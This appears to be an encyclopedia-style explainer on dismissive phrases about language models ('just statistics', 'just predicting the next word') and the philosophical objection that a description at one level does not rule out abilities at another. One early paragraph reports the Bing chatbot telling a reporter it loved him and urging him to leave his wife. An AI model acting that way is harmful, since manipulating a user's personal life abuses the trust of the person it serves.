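# "Just statistics", "just predicting the next word": reductive descriptions of AI and the level-of-description objection

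## The phrases people use and the machine they describe

A reductive description of an artificial intelligence (AI) system describes its parts, operations or training task and treats that description as complete. Familiar examples are "just statistics", "just matrix multiplication" and "just predicting the next word". People mostly apply these phrases to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and many conclude that such systems cannot do very much or cannot be dangerous. The usual reply, the level-of-description objection, is that a true description of a machine at one level (say, its arithmetic) does not by itself rule out an ability that appears at another level (the tasks it completes).

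Tyler Austin Harper of The Atlantic published a much-quoted version of the dismissal on June 6, 2025. In *What Happens When People Don't Understand How AI Works*, he wrote that language models produce text by "making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another". The blog post *AI and the man behind the curtain* quotes the line and adds that it oversimplifies but gets at the heart of the matter. On July 6, Halvar Flake, who blogs about reverse engineering and mathematics at ADD / XOR / ROL, complained in *A non-anthropomorphized view of LLMs* that intelligent people in debates on AI safety credit LLMs with almost magical powers. He described them as "just MatMul with interspersed nonlinearities", where MatMul is short for matrix multiplication.

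In *Profound confusion vexes AI 'doomers'* (January 5, 2026), the mathematician and economist Michael Edesess discussed a well-known episode in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the New York Times reporter Kevin Roose that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Edesess found nothing mysterious in this. He argued that the model had learned from text such as romance novels which words tend to follow a prompt like Roose's, and that it did what its designers built it to do. The following month, in Today in Tabs' *A.I. Isn't People*, Rusty Foster called an LLM "a statistical model of data connected to a mechanism for producing more data". His main example was a program by Andrej Karpathy that implements a complete small language model in 200 lines of Python. Foster argued that commercial models differ from it only in scale and efficiency.

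Other writers vary the wording. Gleb Lisikh, an IT manager writing in the Western Standard, uses the phrases "supercharged autocomplete engines" and "statistical guessing dressed up in conversation". TechCentral.ie's September 2026 column *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* refers to "GPUs adding up ones and zeros" (GPUs are the chips that run these models). "Advanced form of curve fitting" comes from TechRadar's *Quote of the day by computer scientist Judea Pearl*. "Stochastic parrot", the most famous label, began as the title of a more careful argument, which a later section discusses.

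Some people use these phrases only to describe the technology. The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick described LLMs as "neural networks predicting the next word" on Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* (2025) to tell listeners what sort of program they are. Despite its dismissive title, MSNI Stats Tips' *Large Language Models are Just Statistics* (2025) is a friendly tutorial written to reassure people who work with data that they already know much of the method. The dispute is about what follows from these descriptions, and readers need a rough picture of the machine to judge that.

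### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary its designers fix in advance. The designers decide, for instance, whether "such" and "Such" are the same token and whether a comma gets its own. The model replaces each token with a list of numbers called a vector. Real models use lists of 768 to more than 12,288 numbers, according to UC Berkeley D-Lab's *Matrix Multiplication in LLMs*, and single positions in the list do not correspond neatly to human concepts.

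The rest is arithmetic on those lists. *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey by the philosophers Millière and Buckner (2026), describes a neural network as layers of connected nodes, or "neurons", in which each connection has an adjustable number, its weight. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds up the results and applies a further function to the sum. Suppose a neuron receives the inputs 2 and 3 and has the weights 0.5 and −1. Its sum is 0.5 × 2 + (−1) × 3 = −2. One common choice of function turns every negative number into 0, so the neuron passes on 0. A layer does this for thousands of neurons at once, and if we write all its weights in a rectangular array, a matrix, we can compute all the sums with one matrix multiplication.

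The further function is what Flake means by a nonlinearity. Without it, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer, because multiplying by one matrix and then by a second gives the same result as multiplying once by a suitable third. Taken strictly, "just matrix multiplication" is therefore false of these systems, and Flake's longer wording is accurate.

Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. Its distinctive part is attention, a calculation that updates the vector for each token by mixing in information from other tokens in the text, in proportion to their relevance. In Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets the model connect "it" with "class". Each layer runs many of these calculations, called attention heads, side by side, and different heads can specialise in different relations, such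 as which subject a verb agrees with. Through successive layers, each token's vector comes to depend more on its context.

After the last layer, the model converts the result into P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁), the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given all the tokens so far. The explainer *Mathematics of LLMs 2026* (2026) defines an LLM as a system that, given some text, "assigns probabilities to what word might come next".

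This simplified example shows the whole step with invented numbers. The prompt is "She put the kettle on the", and the vocabulary has only four candidates.

| Candidate token | Probability | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| stove | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| table | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| counter | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| shelf | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

A short piece of ordinary code now picks one candidate. It can lay the probabilities end to end, so that "stove" covers the range from 0 to 0.60, "table" the range from 0.60 to 0.85 and so on, and then draw a random number between 0 and 1. If the draw is 0.71, the code appends "table", and the text becomes "She put the kettle on the table". The whole network then runs again on the longer text to produce new probabilities, perhaps favouring a full stop or "and". If the draw had been 0.30, the text would have continued from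 "stove", and a later sentence about boiling water would have become more likely. A chatbot writes a page by repeating this loop many hundreds of times.

The two right-hand columns show the effect of a setting called temperature (T). The code raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely token, and a higher one spreads it across the others. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* credits the freedom to choose less likely tokens with making the language more creative and human-sounding. Edesess's statement that a chatbot produces the sequence "most likely to follow the prompt" is therefore slightly inaccurate even for the output step, since chatbots often pick a token other than the most likely one.

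### Pretraining and post-training

The weights come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, developers run the network over text, often trillions of words of it, and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve the model's predictions of the next token. This produces a base model, which continues any text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of prompts with good responses, and then use human rankings of its answers to train it to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones.

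The journalist Kelsey Piper replied to Harper in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026). She installed the base version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and typed "who was the president in 1880". Instead of answering, the model continued the text with an invented history of a president who resigned under fire and "was elected to Congress in 1887". When she added a request for iambic pentameter, the model continued that text too, with a story about a Mrs. Taylor and her letters. Current chatbots try to answer both prompts. Piper concluded that Harper's description is false of systems like ChatGPT, because next-token prediction is only the first stage of building them, and that almost all the intelligent behaviour we see comes from the later work.

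A reader objected in the comments that LLMs are next-token predictors at every stage. The reader argued that fine-tuning merely shifts the probabilities and that almost all of a model's information is already in the base model. The reader is right about the mechanics, since a post-trained chatbot still generates one token at a time from a list of probabilities. But those probabilities now depend partly on which answers the developers rewarded, and they no longer estimate how a web page would continue. Piper's experiment cannot settle where the ability comes from, because GPT-2 is tiny by present standards, as she concedes, and a large base model would continue her question far more sensibly.

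### What each phrase describes

Each phrase describes a different feature of this machine. "Matrix multiplication" refers to the operation that the chips carry out, billions of times for each use of a chatbot. The phrase applies equally well to image classifiers, GPT-2 and the strongest current model.

"Statistics" refers to the type of model. In *Do Large Language Models (Really) Need Statistical Foundations?*, Weijie Su (2025) calls LLMs "inherently statistical models" because they depend heavily on data and generate text by a random process. Su is a statistician who argues that LLM research needs more statistics, so he treats the label as a reason to study the systems closely.

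"Predicting the next word" is ambiguous, which causes much of the quarrel between Piper and her critic. It may refer to the pretraining task, in which case it is accurate for a base model but incomplete for a chatbot. Or it may refer to the output step, the loop in the kettle example, which all these chatbots go through. "Predicting" suits the training task better, because at the output step there is no existing next word to get right, and whatever the code selects becomes the next word.

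Foster's 200 lines of code describe the procedure for training and running a model. The code fits on a page, but a particular model's behaviour also depends on the weights that training produces, which do not. Foster takes the short program as proof that people understand LLMs "perfectly well". A programmer writing on the blog Made of Bugs explains why that conclusion is too hasty. Anyone can trace a model step by step and read every weight, but researchers want to know the higher-level algorithm those numbers carry out, in a form that helps people predict what the model will do. Both writers can be right, since Foster is describing the training and running procedure and the programmer is describing what the trained weights do.

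### Capability, understanding and consciousness

The phrases also conflate three questions about such a machine. The first is capability, or what the system can reliably do, such as repair a program or translate a contract. The second is understanding, or whether it grasps what its words mean, and people disagree about both the test for that and the answer. The third is consciousness, or whether it has any experience at all. The answers to these questions can differ. People can establish that a chess program beats grandmasters by playing it, without deciding whether it understands chess or feels anything when it wins.

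Sceptics disagree about which of these to deny. Flake, on ADD / XOR / ROL, grants that LLMs solve many problems that no algorithm could solve before, expects the list to keep growing and thinks their impact might rival that of electrification. He objects to talk of consciousness, ethics or values. Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, calls an LLM "a dense set of numerical rules" and won't call it "intelligent", but accepts that LLMs "certainly do things". Lisikh goes much further, holding that word prediction can never become reasoning however large the models grow, which is a claim about capability. Harper's article denies that LLMs understand or think, but according to Piper he has also promoted it as a rebuttal of the claim that AI will transform employment soon. If so, he has moved from understanding to capability without arguing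 for the step, since employers pay for finished work whether or not the system that produced it understands it.

Adam Cheyer, who co-founded the company behind the Siri voice assistant, told Freethink in *Siri co-founder* that he used to dismiss LLMs with "it's all probabilities". He now thinks a model of understanding "fell out as a side effect" of predicting the next word, but he still distinguishes understanding from feeling.

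The main question here is what AI systems can do. In the nothing-but argument, a speaker reasons that because a system is just X, it cannot do C. X may be matrix multiplication, statistics or next-token prediction, and C is whatever ability the speaker wants to rule out.

The argument matters to the debate on catastrophic risk because the warnings in that debate are mostly about what AI systems will be able to do. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. If the nothing-but argument is sound, a description of the software is enough to dismiss such warnings, without testing what any system does. Edesess used it in roughly this way against the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing from how LLMs learn word sequences that their responses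 are "not inherently dangerous". On the book's website, *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?* answers that predicting tokens well "requires understanding the world".

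## "Nothing but" as a named fallacy

People made the "nothing but" argument, mostly about human beings, long before language models existed. Over the past century, its critics have given it several names, each for a slightly different mistake.

### From James to "nothing-buttery"

William James, in *Pragmatism* (1907), sorted thinkers into the "tender-minded", who start from principles and lean towards religion, and the "tough-minded", who start from facts and lean towards materialism. He thought 150 years of scientific progress had favoured the tough-minded. In their picture of the world, he complained, "what is higher is explained by what is lower" and is always treated as "nothing but" something inferior. One example he gave was Herbert Spencer's account of the world's history as a redistribution of matter and motion. In this passage James objected that the outlook was depressing, but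 he did not claim that it was illogical.

By the 1930s the phrase had become a noun. In a 1935 review of Carl Jung's *Modern Man in Search of a Soul* for the journal Mind, W. J. H. Sprott praised Jung for not explaining away spiritual aspiration and called the opposite attitude "'nothing-but'-ism". In *The Human Brain* (1955), John Pfeiffer wrote that he had heard people call the brain "nothing but a machine", usually in a slurring tone and to end the discussion. He reported that "one investigator" called this "nothing buttery" thinking, and he considered it an insult to both the brain and the machines.

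*Guide to the Brain* (1956), a review of Pfeiffer's book, did the same thing to computers. It called the "electronic brains" of the day simple and dismissed the idea that one might think originally, arguing that whoever writes a machine's instructions practically designs the machine. The review at least gave a reason, which suited the programs of 1956 but suits neural networks less well, because nobody writes their weights by hand.

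Donald MacKay (1922–1987), a Scottish scientist who worked on information theory, artificial intelligence and neuroscience and also wrote in defence of Christianity, made the word popular in the 1970s and had a worked-out argument to go with it. He probably did not coin it, though writers often credit him with it, as Coghill (2023) does in *A Critical Analysis of Donald M. MacKay's Contribution to Theology and Science*. The expression was current in American English from 1953, and the book that Coghill cites for it, *The Clockwork Image*, appeared in 1974. Pfeiffer did not name his investigator, who could conceivably be MacKay, but nothing in the passage points to him. Hugo Meynell's encyclopedia entry *Reductionism* credits the philosopher Gilbert Ryle with a variant, "nothing but-ery".

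### MacKay's two complete descriptions

MacKay's main example is a written message, "He's taken the set", printed on a sheet of paper. A chemist could record the position and composition of every dot of ink without mentioning what the sentence means, and a linguist could describe its grammar and meaning without mentioning ink. If the chemist concluded that the paper holds nothing but ink, and therefore no message, the conclusion would be false even though everything in the chemical report was true.

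MacKay called two such descriptions complementary. Coghill gives the final version of his definition, which has four conditions:

1. The descriptions purport to refer to the same thing.
2. Each is in principle exhaustive, in that it need leave none of the entities or events unaccounted for.
3. They make different assertions.
4. The concepts in each have preconditions of use that exclude those of the other, so each necessarily omits something significant that the other includes.

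On this view, a complete log of a chatbot's multiplications and the statement that the chatbot has translated a contract can both be true of the same event. MacKay's argument shows only that the two descriptions are compatible. Someone still has to read the translation to find out whether it is good.

He knew that people would overuse the idea, and wrote in 1953 that complementarity was no panacea. The difficult task, he wrote, was to find a rigorous way of detecting when two statements are *not* complementary. His example was the old belief that a child is born with a hare-lip because a hare crossed the pregnant mother's path, which genetics refutes rather than complements. Coghill explains that the hare differs from the message written in ink because a different message would have needed a different arrangement of ink, whereas the genes would have produced the same lip with or without the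 hare. We can apply the same test to claims about AI. Anyone who claims that a chess-playing model keeps track of the board must also accept that certain numbers inside it would have been different if a piece had stood elsewhere.

MacKay thought that the lower level still matters to the higher one. He described an analogue computer that solves a differential equation, which an engineer understands as a circuit and a mathematician as a calculation. If a resistor blows, the mathematician can no longer trust the answer. Coghill adds that "He's taken the set" reports the score at a tennis match but may report the sale of some plates in an antique shop, although the ink is identical. Even a perfect description of the paper therefore leaves out the surroundings that help to fix the meaning. This matters more to disputes about whether language models mean anything than to disputes about what they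 can do.

Meynell lists a chain of reductions in which love is nothing but sex, sex is nothing but body chemistry, and body chemistry is nothing but a dance of particles. Anyone who uses "nothing but" to deny an ability has trouble stopping partway down such a chain. "Matrix multiplication" on a chip is nothing but charge moving through silicon, so by the same reasoning the chip could not multiply matrices. Meynell also calls the reduction of thought to chemistry self-refuting. He argues that taking chemists seriously means supposing they write what they do for good reasons, which complete physical determination would rule out. But this accepts an assumption MacKay rejected, that a complete physical account leaves no room for any other account.

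MacKay also debated the behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner in public. Skinner held that psychologists could explain behaviour without appealing to mental or neurological states. But he accepted that such states exist and considered himself an opponent of reductionism, so the charge of nothing-buttery only partly fits him. David Washburn defended Skinner's side of the debate in a 1997 article in *Philosophical Psychology*, subtitled "A case for 'nothing buttery'".

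### Good and greedy reduction

Daniel Dennett also used Skinner as an example, but he was a committed reductionist himself. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) he distinguished good reductionism, which explains a thing through its parts and their interactions, from greedy reductionism. Greedy reductionists "skip whole layers or levels of theory" in their hurry to explain everything. Cranes, in Dennett's terms, are real mechanisms that build complex things out of simpler ones, and skyhooks are fake explanations, such as miracles, that have no support. Good reductionists think we can explain all design without skyhooks, while greedy ones think we can do it without cranes as well. Dennett considered Skinner greedy because Skinner thought operant conditioning, the process by which rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent, could account for all mentality in pigeons and people alike.

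"It just predicts the next word" is greedy in this sense when a speaker offers it as the full explanation of how a chatbot repairs a computer program. The training task is part of the explanation, but the speaker has left out what the network computes from the faulty code and how that leads to the correction. A researcher who filled in those steps would still be giving an entirely mechanical account, so Dennett's objection does not require crediting the machines with magic, as people like Flake suspect their opponents of doing.

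Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Reductionism* (2008) takes a still more austere view, arguing that reality has only its most basic level and that the other levels belong to our models, or "maps", of it. An engineer's computer model of a Boeing 747 may not represent a single quark, although the aeroplane is made of them. A model built only from quarks would be far too large to run, but it would implicitly contain every fact about the wings, and someone studying it could work out where they were. MacKay and Dennett would each dispute parts of this. But even on Yudkowsky's view the aeroplane flies, so a person can accept his whole account of what exists and still reject the nothing-but argument.

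In another essay from 2008, *Explaining vs. Explaining Away*, he discussed Keats's complaint that cold philosophy would empty the mines of gnomes and unweave the rainbow. Science explained away the gnomes, which had never existed, but it only explained the rainbow, which is still there. Chess machines provide an example of each. The Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century automaton, seemed to play chess, and the discovery of a human player hidden inside explained away its ability. A modern chess engine plays just as well after a programmer explains how it searches through possible moves.

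### The redescription fallacy

The term "redescription fallacy", which philosophers now apply to arguments about language models, comes from Millière and Buckner's *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). Critics commit the fallacy when they argue that a system cannot model some cognitive capacity simply because we can explain its operations in less abstract and more deflationary terms, usually statistical calculations, linear algebra or next-token prediction. Millière and Buckner compare this to arguing that a piano could never produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings. They add that such arguments are valid only if the critic also has evidence that a system of the kind described inherently cannot have that capacity.

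In their 2026 survey, Millière and Buckner restated the fallacy more narrowly, as the inference that because LLMs are pretrained to minimise next-token prediction error, they only predict tokens and so cannot have sophisticated capabilities such as reasoning. Critics who reason this way ignore post-training and mistake the objective that shaped a system for a complete description of what it does.

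The newer version concerns what a model can do, while the 2024 version concerned whether it could serve as a model of the mind. The newer version is also narrower. It applies to "just predicting the next word" as a remark about training, but no longer to "just matrix multiplication", which doesn't refer to a training objective. Nor does it apply to a critic who uses the next-word phrase to describe the output step, since that critic has neither forgotten post-training nor mistaken an objective for a description. The 2024 version still applies to this critic, who has yet to show that a system producing one token at a time cannot reason.

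The fallacy of composition, an older fallacy found in logic textbooks, is closely related. It is the inference that a whole must lack a property because each of its parts lacks it. An example is "No single multiplication in the network can translate a sentence, so the network cannot translate." The redescription fallacy does not need this step from part to whole. A critic who argues that the network is one enormous calculation and therefore cannot translate is already talking about the entire system.

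The genetic fallacy is judging something by its origin when its present merits can be examined. Someone commits it by declaring a mathematical proof wrong because a text predictor wrote it, when a mathematician could check the proof line by line. The 2026 version of the redescription fallacy is similar in that it also starts from a system's history, but here the critic treats that history as a description of how the system works now. Origins can still be evidence, so a reader with no time to check a proof has good reason to ask who or what wrote it.

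### Whether "fallacy" is fair

Like most everyday arguments, the nothing-but argument may leave a premise unstated. "This system is X, so it cannot do C" becomes valid once the speaker adds that nothing that is X can do C. The conclusion is then as well supported as that premise.

A reductive description sometimes gives excellent support for a claim about what a system cannot do. ELIZA, the program that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, imitated a psychotherapist by finding keywords in the user's sentence and fitting the remaining words into a stock reply. "I am very unhappy these days" could produce "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" Anyone who reasons that ELIZA is just keyword substitution, and so cannot work out a tax bill, is right, because its rules can be read and none of them calculates tax. Similarly, a piano's hammer falls away from the string after striking it,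 so a pianist cannot make a held note swell. These descriptions are specific enough to rule out some abilities, whereas "matrix multiplication" rules out very few, because it fits networks whose abilities differ enormously.

A speaker may also intend something weaker than proof. For decades, programs that predicted words from statistics were poor at nearly everything else, so a person who heard in 2015 that a system was "autocomplete" had decent grounds for expecting little from it. But that expectation rests on past experience with other programs, and testing the system itself gives better evidence.

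"Fallacy" is therefore a fair word for the argument when the speaker offers only the description. If the speaker also has a reason for thinking that this kind of machine cannot do this kind of task, calling the argument a fallacy is unfair and leaves that reason unanswered. Millière and Buckner accept that a model's training data and objective plausibly constrain what it can learn, and that complexity theory yields provable bounds on what transformers can compute under various constraints.

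In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up replies its programmers had stored in advance. In their earlier paper, Millière and Buckner propose treating the deflationary suspicion that LLMs are Blockheads as a null hypothesis, a default assumption that evidence has to overturn. They point out that psychologists who study animals have worked this way for more than a century, trying to rule out simple explanations such as reflexes before they accept richer ones. They conclude that LLMs are more than Blockheads, because LLMs can blend patterns from their training text into new outputs as well as repeat stretches of it. A sceptic who adopts this method is in a much stronger position than one who stops at "it's just statistics", because an experiment can refute the claim that an LLM only looks up stored answers.

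### Why the descriptions persuade

Weizenbaum described the psychological side of this in his 1966 paper on ELIZA. It opens with the saying that to explain is to explain away, which he thought truer of computer programs than of anything else. Once someone explains a program's workings in plain language, "its magic crumbles away". The observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves the program from the shelf for intelligent things to the shelf for curiosities. Weizenbaum wanted his readers to do this with ELIZA, and they were right to, because the rules he laid out accounted for everything it did.

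The feeling is a poor guide in other cases, because it depends on how well the observer follows the explanation, and the program does the same things before and after it is explained. Foster's 200-line example can prompt the same feeling, but a programmer able to write those lines still could not have written a commercial model's weights.

Experiments on explanation suggest a further reason. Psychologists had already found that non-experts are more satisfied with explanations of psychological findings that include neuroscience, even when the neuroscience is irrelevant. In *The Seductive Allure Is a Reductive Allure*, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016) tested whether this effect was specific to neuroscience. They gave people explanations of findings from physics, chemistry, biology, neuroscience, psychology and social science. Some explanations kept to the terms of the field, while others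 also mentioned smaller components or more fundamental processes that added nothing to the logic. People preferred the explanations with the reductive detail, and not only in psychology.

The experiments support only part of the story about AI. Participants rated how satisfying an explanation was, and nobody asked them to infer from it that something was impossible. The results do make it plausible that "it's matrix multiplication" sounds like a better explanation of a chatbot than it is.

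James would have looked for the cause in temperament instead. He thought that philosophers' temperaments "load" the evidence for them, and that they never mention this strongest of their premises. The word "just" often does carry such an attitude. Pfeiffer heard it in the slurring tone, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson mocks the habit by calling it "Justaism". But temperament can push in either direction, and so can the taste for reductive detail. A report that researchers have found a "circuit" for some skill inside a language model may strike readers as better evidence than it is, simply because it mentions the parts.

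## The level-of-description objection, premise by premise

Once a speaker supplies the missing premise, the nothing-but argument has three steps:

1. System S is X.
2. Nothing that is X can do C.
3. Therefore S cannot do C.

People who raise the level-of-description objection accept premise 1, since a chatbot does multiply matrices and write one token at a time. They object that the speaker has given no reason to believe premise 2, which covers every system that fits the description, including ones nobody has built yet.

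The word "just" makes premise 1 ambiguous, which helps to hide the gap in the argument. "It is just statistics" may mean that the statistical description covers everything the machine does. Objectors can accept that. But it may also mean that the machine can do only the sort of thing people associate with statistics, such as working out averages. In that sense, premise 1 already contains the conclusion. Someone who points to the source code to prove the first claim and then argues from the second has switched premises.

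Premise 2 is especially hard to support when X is very general. A network multiplies matrices and gives a probability for every token both before training, when its weights are random and its text is gibberish, and after training, when it can translate a contract. Millière and Buckner similarly argue that a model's architecture, training objective, size and training data are often not enough to establish what it can do. Researchers also need evidence from its behaviour and from experiments on its internal workings.

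### A calculator described three ways

A simple pocket calculator that only adds whole numbers might hold each number on eight wires, each near either 0 or 3 volts. An electrical engineer could describe the calculator in terms of voltages, saying that pressing the keys raises some wires to 3 volts, transistors switch, and the eight output wires settle into a new pattern. A chip designer would call it an eight-bit binary adder, in which each wire stands for a binary digit, or bit, and the bits are worth 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Its owner would call it a device that adds.

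Suppose the owner keys in 17 + 25. In binary, 17 is 00010001 (16 + 1) and 25 is 00011001 (16 + 8 + 1). The adder adds the columns from right to left, as people do on paper. In the rightmost column, 1 + 1 makes 2, which is 10 in binary, so the adder puts down 0 and carries 1 into the next column. The same thing happens in the column worth 16. The result is 00101010, which is 32 + 8 + 2 = 42.

The owner needs none of this, because anyone who knows that the device adds can do the sum and expect 42. The engineer could calculate how every transistor responds and predict that the second, fourth and sixth output wires from the right will be at 3 volts. But the engineer could not tell that this pattern means 42 without the chip designer's description of what each wire stands for.

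Now the owner keys in 200 + 100 and expects 300. The display shows 44. Eight bits can hold nothing above 255, so the adder has nowhere to put the last carry, which is worth 256, and 300 − 256 = 44. The chip designer could have said in advance exactly which sums would go wrong, namely all those above 255. (Most real calculators handle decimal digits separately and show an error when a result is too long, but that limit also comes from the machinery and not from the idea of addition.)

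| Description | Prediction for 17 + 25 | Prediction for 200 + 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A device that adds | 42 | 300 (wrong) |
| An eight-bit binary adder | 42 | 44 |
| Voltages on the output wires, counted from the right | Wires 2, 4 and 6 high | Wires 3, 4 and 6 high |

A nothing-but argument about this calculator would be that the calculator is voltages, nothing that is voltages can add, and so the calculator cannot add. The second premise is false, since the calculator is voltages and can add. But critics are right to look for limits in the machinery, as the overflow shows. We can work out that the calculator will never show 300 from the fact that it has eight bits, but not from the fact that it is voltages.

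### Marr, Putnam and Fodor on levels

The neuroscientist David Marr gave the best-known account of such levels in *Vision* (1982). At the computational level, researchers ask what problem a system solves. At the algorithmic level, they ask how it represents its inputs and outputs and what steps it takes. At the implementation level, they ask what physical parts carry out those steps. For the calculator, the answers are addition, carrying binary digits from right to left, and transistors switching between two voltages. Someone with an abacus solves the same problem by different steps, and a machine made of cogs could carry out the binary steps. Knowing the answer at one level therefore narrows the possible answers at the others but doesn't determine them.

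The popular phrases about AI belong at different levels of Marr's scheme. "Matrix multiplication" is close to the implementation level, at the bottom. "Predicting the next word" names the problem that developers set in pretraining, so it belongs at the top, and it doesn't specify how a network solves that problem. A table of word frequencies and a modern chatbot both predict the next word, but by very different steps.

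Hilary Putnam's essay *Philosophy and Our Mental Life* (1975) explains why a higher-level account can be the better one. He imagined a board with a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch high, and a cubical peg with sides of 15/16 of an inch. The peg goes through the square hole but not the round one. A physicist could in principle calculate every possible path of the peg's atoms and show that none leads through the round hole. Putnam thought this a terrible explanation, if it was one at all. The better explanation is that the peg and the board are rigid and the diagonal of the peg's face, about 1.33 inches, is too long for a one-inch circle. This explanation works for pegs of wood or steel, whereas the physicist would have to redo the calculation for each material.

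The philosopher Elliott Sober replied in 1999 that the atomic account is still an explanation, and that which account we prefer depends on whether we want detail or generality. The disagreement matters to philosophers of science, but Putnam and Sober agree about which hole the peg goes through. When people ask what an AI system can do, they are asking about that kind of fact.

Jerry Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974) extends the point to whole fields of study. Economists have laws about money, such as Gresham's law that bad money drives out good. People have used coins, banknotes, strings of shells and signed cheques as money, and these share no interesting physical property, so no physical description picks out what makes them all money. Fodor's argument counts against versions of premise 2 that rest on the material alone, such as "silicon cannot reason", unless the speaker can say what silicon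 lacks. It does not imply that any material will do, since a heap of sand, for example, cannot add because nothing in it can store a carry.

People who prefer the lower-level description also have to explain why they don't go lower still. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) point out in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that a strict reductionist would call an LLM a number cruncher and deny that it does anything with words. They think people stop at "next-token predictor" because developers adjusted the model's numbers to make it good at predicting tokens. But developers later adjust those numbers again to make it good at answering questions, so by the same reasoning it is also a question answerer.

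They compare LLMs to Play-Doh, which its makers first sold as a wallpaper cleaner and then reworked as a toy. WD-40 was made to displace water, and many people now use it as a lubricant. They consider it still "just a water displacer" because its makers never reworked it much. But they concede that it lubricates well, so classifying a product by what its makers designed or reworked it to do does not tell us what it can do.

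Their other example is more directly about ability. One system answers questions about baseball and another gives baking advice. Both work by next-token prediction, so that fact alone cannot explain why only the baseball system is good at saying who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s. A reductionist can fix the explanation by adding which texts each system learned from. The new description has some predictive value, but it is no longer a single phrase that fits every language model.

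### A chip under the methods of neuroscience

Complete knowledge of a machine's parts does not automatically reveal how it works at higher levels. Jonas and Kording (2017) demonstrated this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* using the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, so Jonas and Kording could simulate the voltage on every wire while the chip started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They then analysed the simulated chip with standard methods for studying brains.

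Neuroscientists often infer what a brain area does from the effects of damage to it. Jonas and Kording copied this method by jamming each transistor in the "on" position in turn and checking whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Jamming 1,565 of the transistors made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two and 186 stopped only one. The transistors carry out simple functions, such as parts of an adder, that are not specific to any game, so it would be careless to conclude from these results that the chip contains "Donkey Kong transistors".

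The other methods did little better. Some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, though the five that Jonas and Kording showed have no direct connection with it. Average activity across regions of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical test for influence between regions found some real links and missed others. When Jonas and Kording compressed the activity of all the transistors into six patterns, they could match some to the chip's clock and to the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

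None of this recovered what engineering students learn about such a chip. The chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and sends numbers to an arithmetic unit. That unit contains an eight-bit adder, like the one in our calculator, made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

Jonas and Kording warn against generalising from chips to brains, and their result concerns particular methods applied to ten seconds of each game. They think they could have searched for an adder if they had known about adders beforehand. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, had made a similar point with a parable in which a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers with hammer damage and learns that the video card is necessary for the display. This finding doesn't establish that she understands the computer.

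For AI, the experiment counts against the view that listing a model's operations amounts to knowing what it can do. It also gives researchers reason to be cautious when they find a number inside a model that rises and falls with some concept, since the transistors that tracked brightness were not computing brightness.

### Shanahan's case for keeping the mechanism in view

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the AI researcher Murray Shanahan gives strong reasons for users to keep next-token prediction in mind when they judge a model's answers. If someone types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and the model supplies "Neil Armstrong", the user has, in an important sense, asked which words are most likely to come next in human text. The same holds for "Twinkle twinkle" and for a prompt about where Frodo Baggins returned after the destruction of the ring. To us, the answers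 are a fact about the world, a line from a nursery rhyme and a fact about a novel, but the model does the same thing each time.

He also distinguishes knowing which words are likely to come next from knowing a fact. Knowing that "Burundi" tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. If the two were the same, he argues, someone who knows that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" would know that twinkle twinkle little, which makes no sense.

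Shanahan answers three obvious replies to his argument. Some people suggest that a large network may have developed inner mechanisms that deserve to be called belief. He answers that the bare model still has no access to the world, so it cannot check its words against it. Others point to post-training, and he answers that human ratings only skew the distribution toward likely words that raters would approve of. Still others argue that a model that solves new reasoning problems must be doing more than next-token prediction. He replies that next-token prediction "is an engineering fact" about LLMs, and he finds it noteworthy that this is enough to solve such problems.

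Shanahan's remarks on reasoning matter most for questions about capability. He thinks it is harder to settle whether LLMs really reason than whether they have beliefs, because logic does not depend on subject matter and so does not require access to the world. But even if a language model matched the record of a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions by fixed logical rules, he would trust the theorem prover more, because the steps of its computation mirror valid steps of inference. To trust the language model fully, he thinks, we would have to reverse-engineer it and find a mechanism of the same kind. This is a good argument about untested cases, since two systems with equal scores may behave differently on the next problem, and knowing how each one works helps us predict which will fail.

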